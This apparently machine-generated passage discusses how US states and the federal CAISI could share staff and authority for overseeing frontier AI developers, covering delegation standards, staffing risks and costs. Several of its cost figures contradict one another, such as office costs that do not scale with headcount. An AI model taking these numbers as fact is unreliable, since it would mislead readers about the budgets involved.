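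A state would have to meet minimum standards for staff, secure storage and stable funding before it took on this work. Cal OES, which has two positions for SB 53, would probably not meet them. To check performance later, federal reviewers could give every state the same set of old company filings with known errors and see which ones its staff found. Congress would also need to list the grounds for taking authority back and require a hearing. Otherwise, an administration could revoke a state's authority to punish it for suing a company the administration favored.

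If the federal government approved a state in January 2029 and used the three-year overlap of federal and state authority from workplace safety, the state would not have sole authority until January 2032. A one-year overlap might be enough for AI, because a reviewer could examine most of a state's work on about six developers in that time.

### What could go wrong

Moving people to Washington could leave the states with nobody to do the work. An office of twelve might manage without three specialists, but neither DIGIT nor Cal OES was close to that size in late 2026. For now, both offices would do better to share records and drafting advice than to lend staff.

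The states may also have the wrong experts for CAISI. The two known leaders in New York are lawyers, while CAISI mostly describes its staff as software engineers, researchers, cybersecurity and biological security experts, and measurement scientists. But a regulator like the one the main bills of December 2026 propose would also need people to register companies, review audits and bring enforcement cases, and state staff will have done much of this before.

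A later administration might cut the federal program again. Borrowed staff are easier to protect than permanent recruits because they can return to their state jobs. If three specialists left for CAISI in March 2029 and stayed for the full four years, they would return in March 2033, two months after the next presidential term began. The state could also keep a copy of every record it sent to Washington, so that a federal closure would not destroy the only set.

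### The cost of keeping both

The main argument for keeping expertise at both levels is that the state and federal governments can do different jobs. CAISI tests models with companies' consent, and state offices can require companies to report. Officials who compared what the offices had learned might notice that a company had told DIGIT one thing and CAISI another. If either office closed, the other would still have some information about the companies.

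At the rate California requested for Cal OES, a twelve-person office would cost about $3.7 million a year, and three would cost about $11 million. That total is around 13 percent of IFP's $84 million estimate for a fully funded CAISI but 43 percent of its $26 million estimate for a minimal one, so the offices would look much more expensive if the federal government also spent little.

Qualified people are harder to find than money. If half the staff in each of the three offices were technical specialists, the states would employ 18 people who might otherwise test models for CAISI. This is a good reason for states not to build their own testing laboratories. A specialist who spends most of the week reading company reports in Sacramento may contribute less to safety than one who tests an unreleased model in Washington.

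Each state could keep a smaller permanent group of two specialists and two lawyers. The three groups together would cost about $3.7 million a year, the same as a single office of twelve. The groups could read filings, maintain records and train new staff if the work grew. They could also meet regularly with CAISI for advice on methods. The Federation of American Scientists proposal for state AI grants includes forums twice a year and a public library of guidance and templates. This arrangement would also suit frontier AI offices because it doesn't require them to exchange confidential files.

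A state that closed its four-person group for four years would save about $4.9 million. If its reporting law also lapsed, it would not receive 64 quarterly summaries from four developers.
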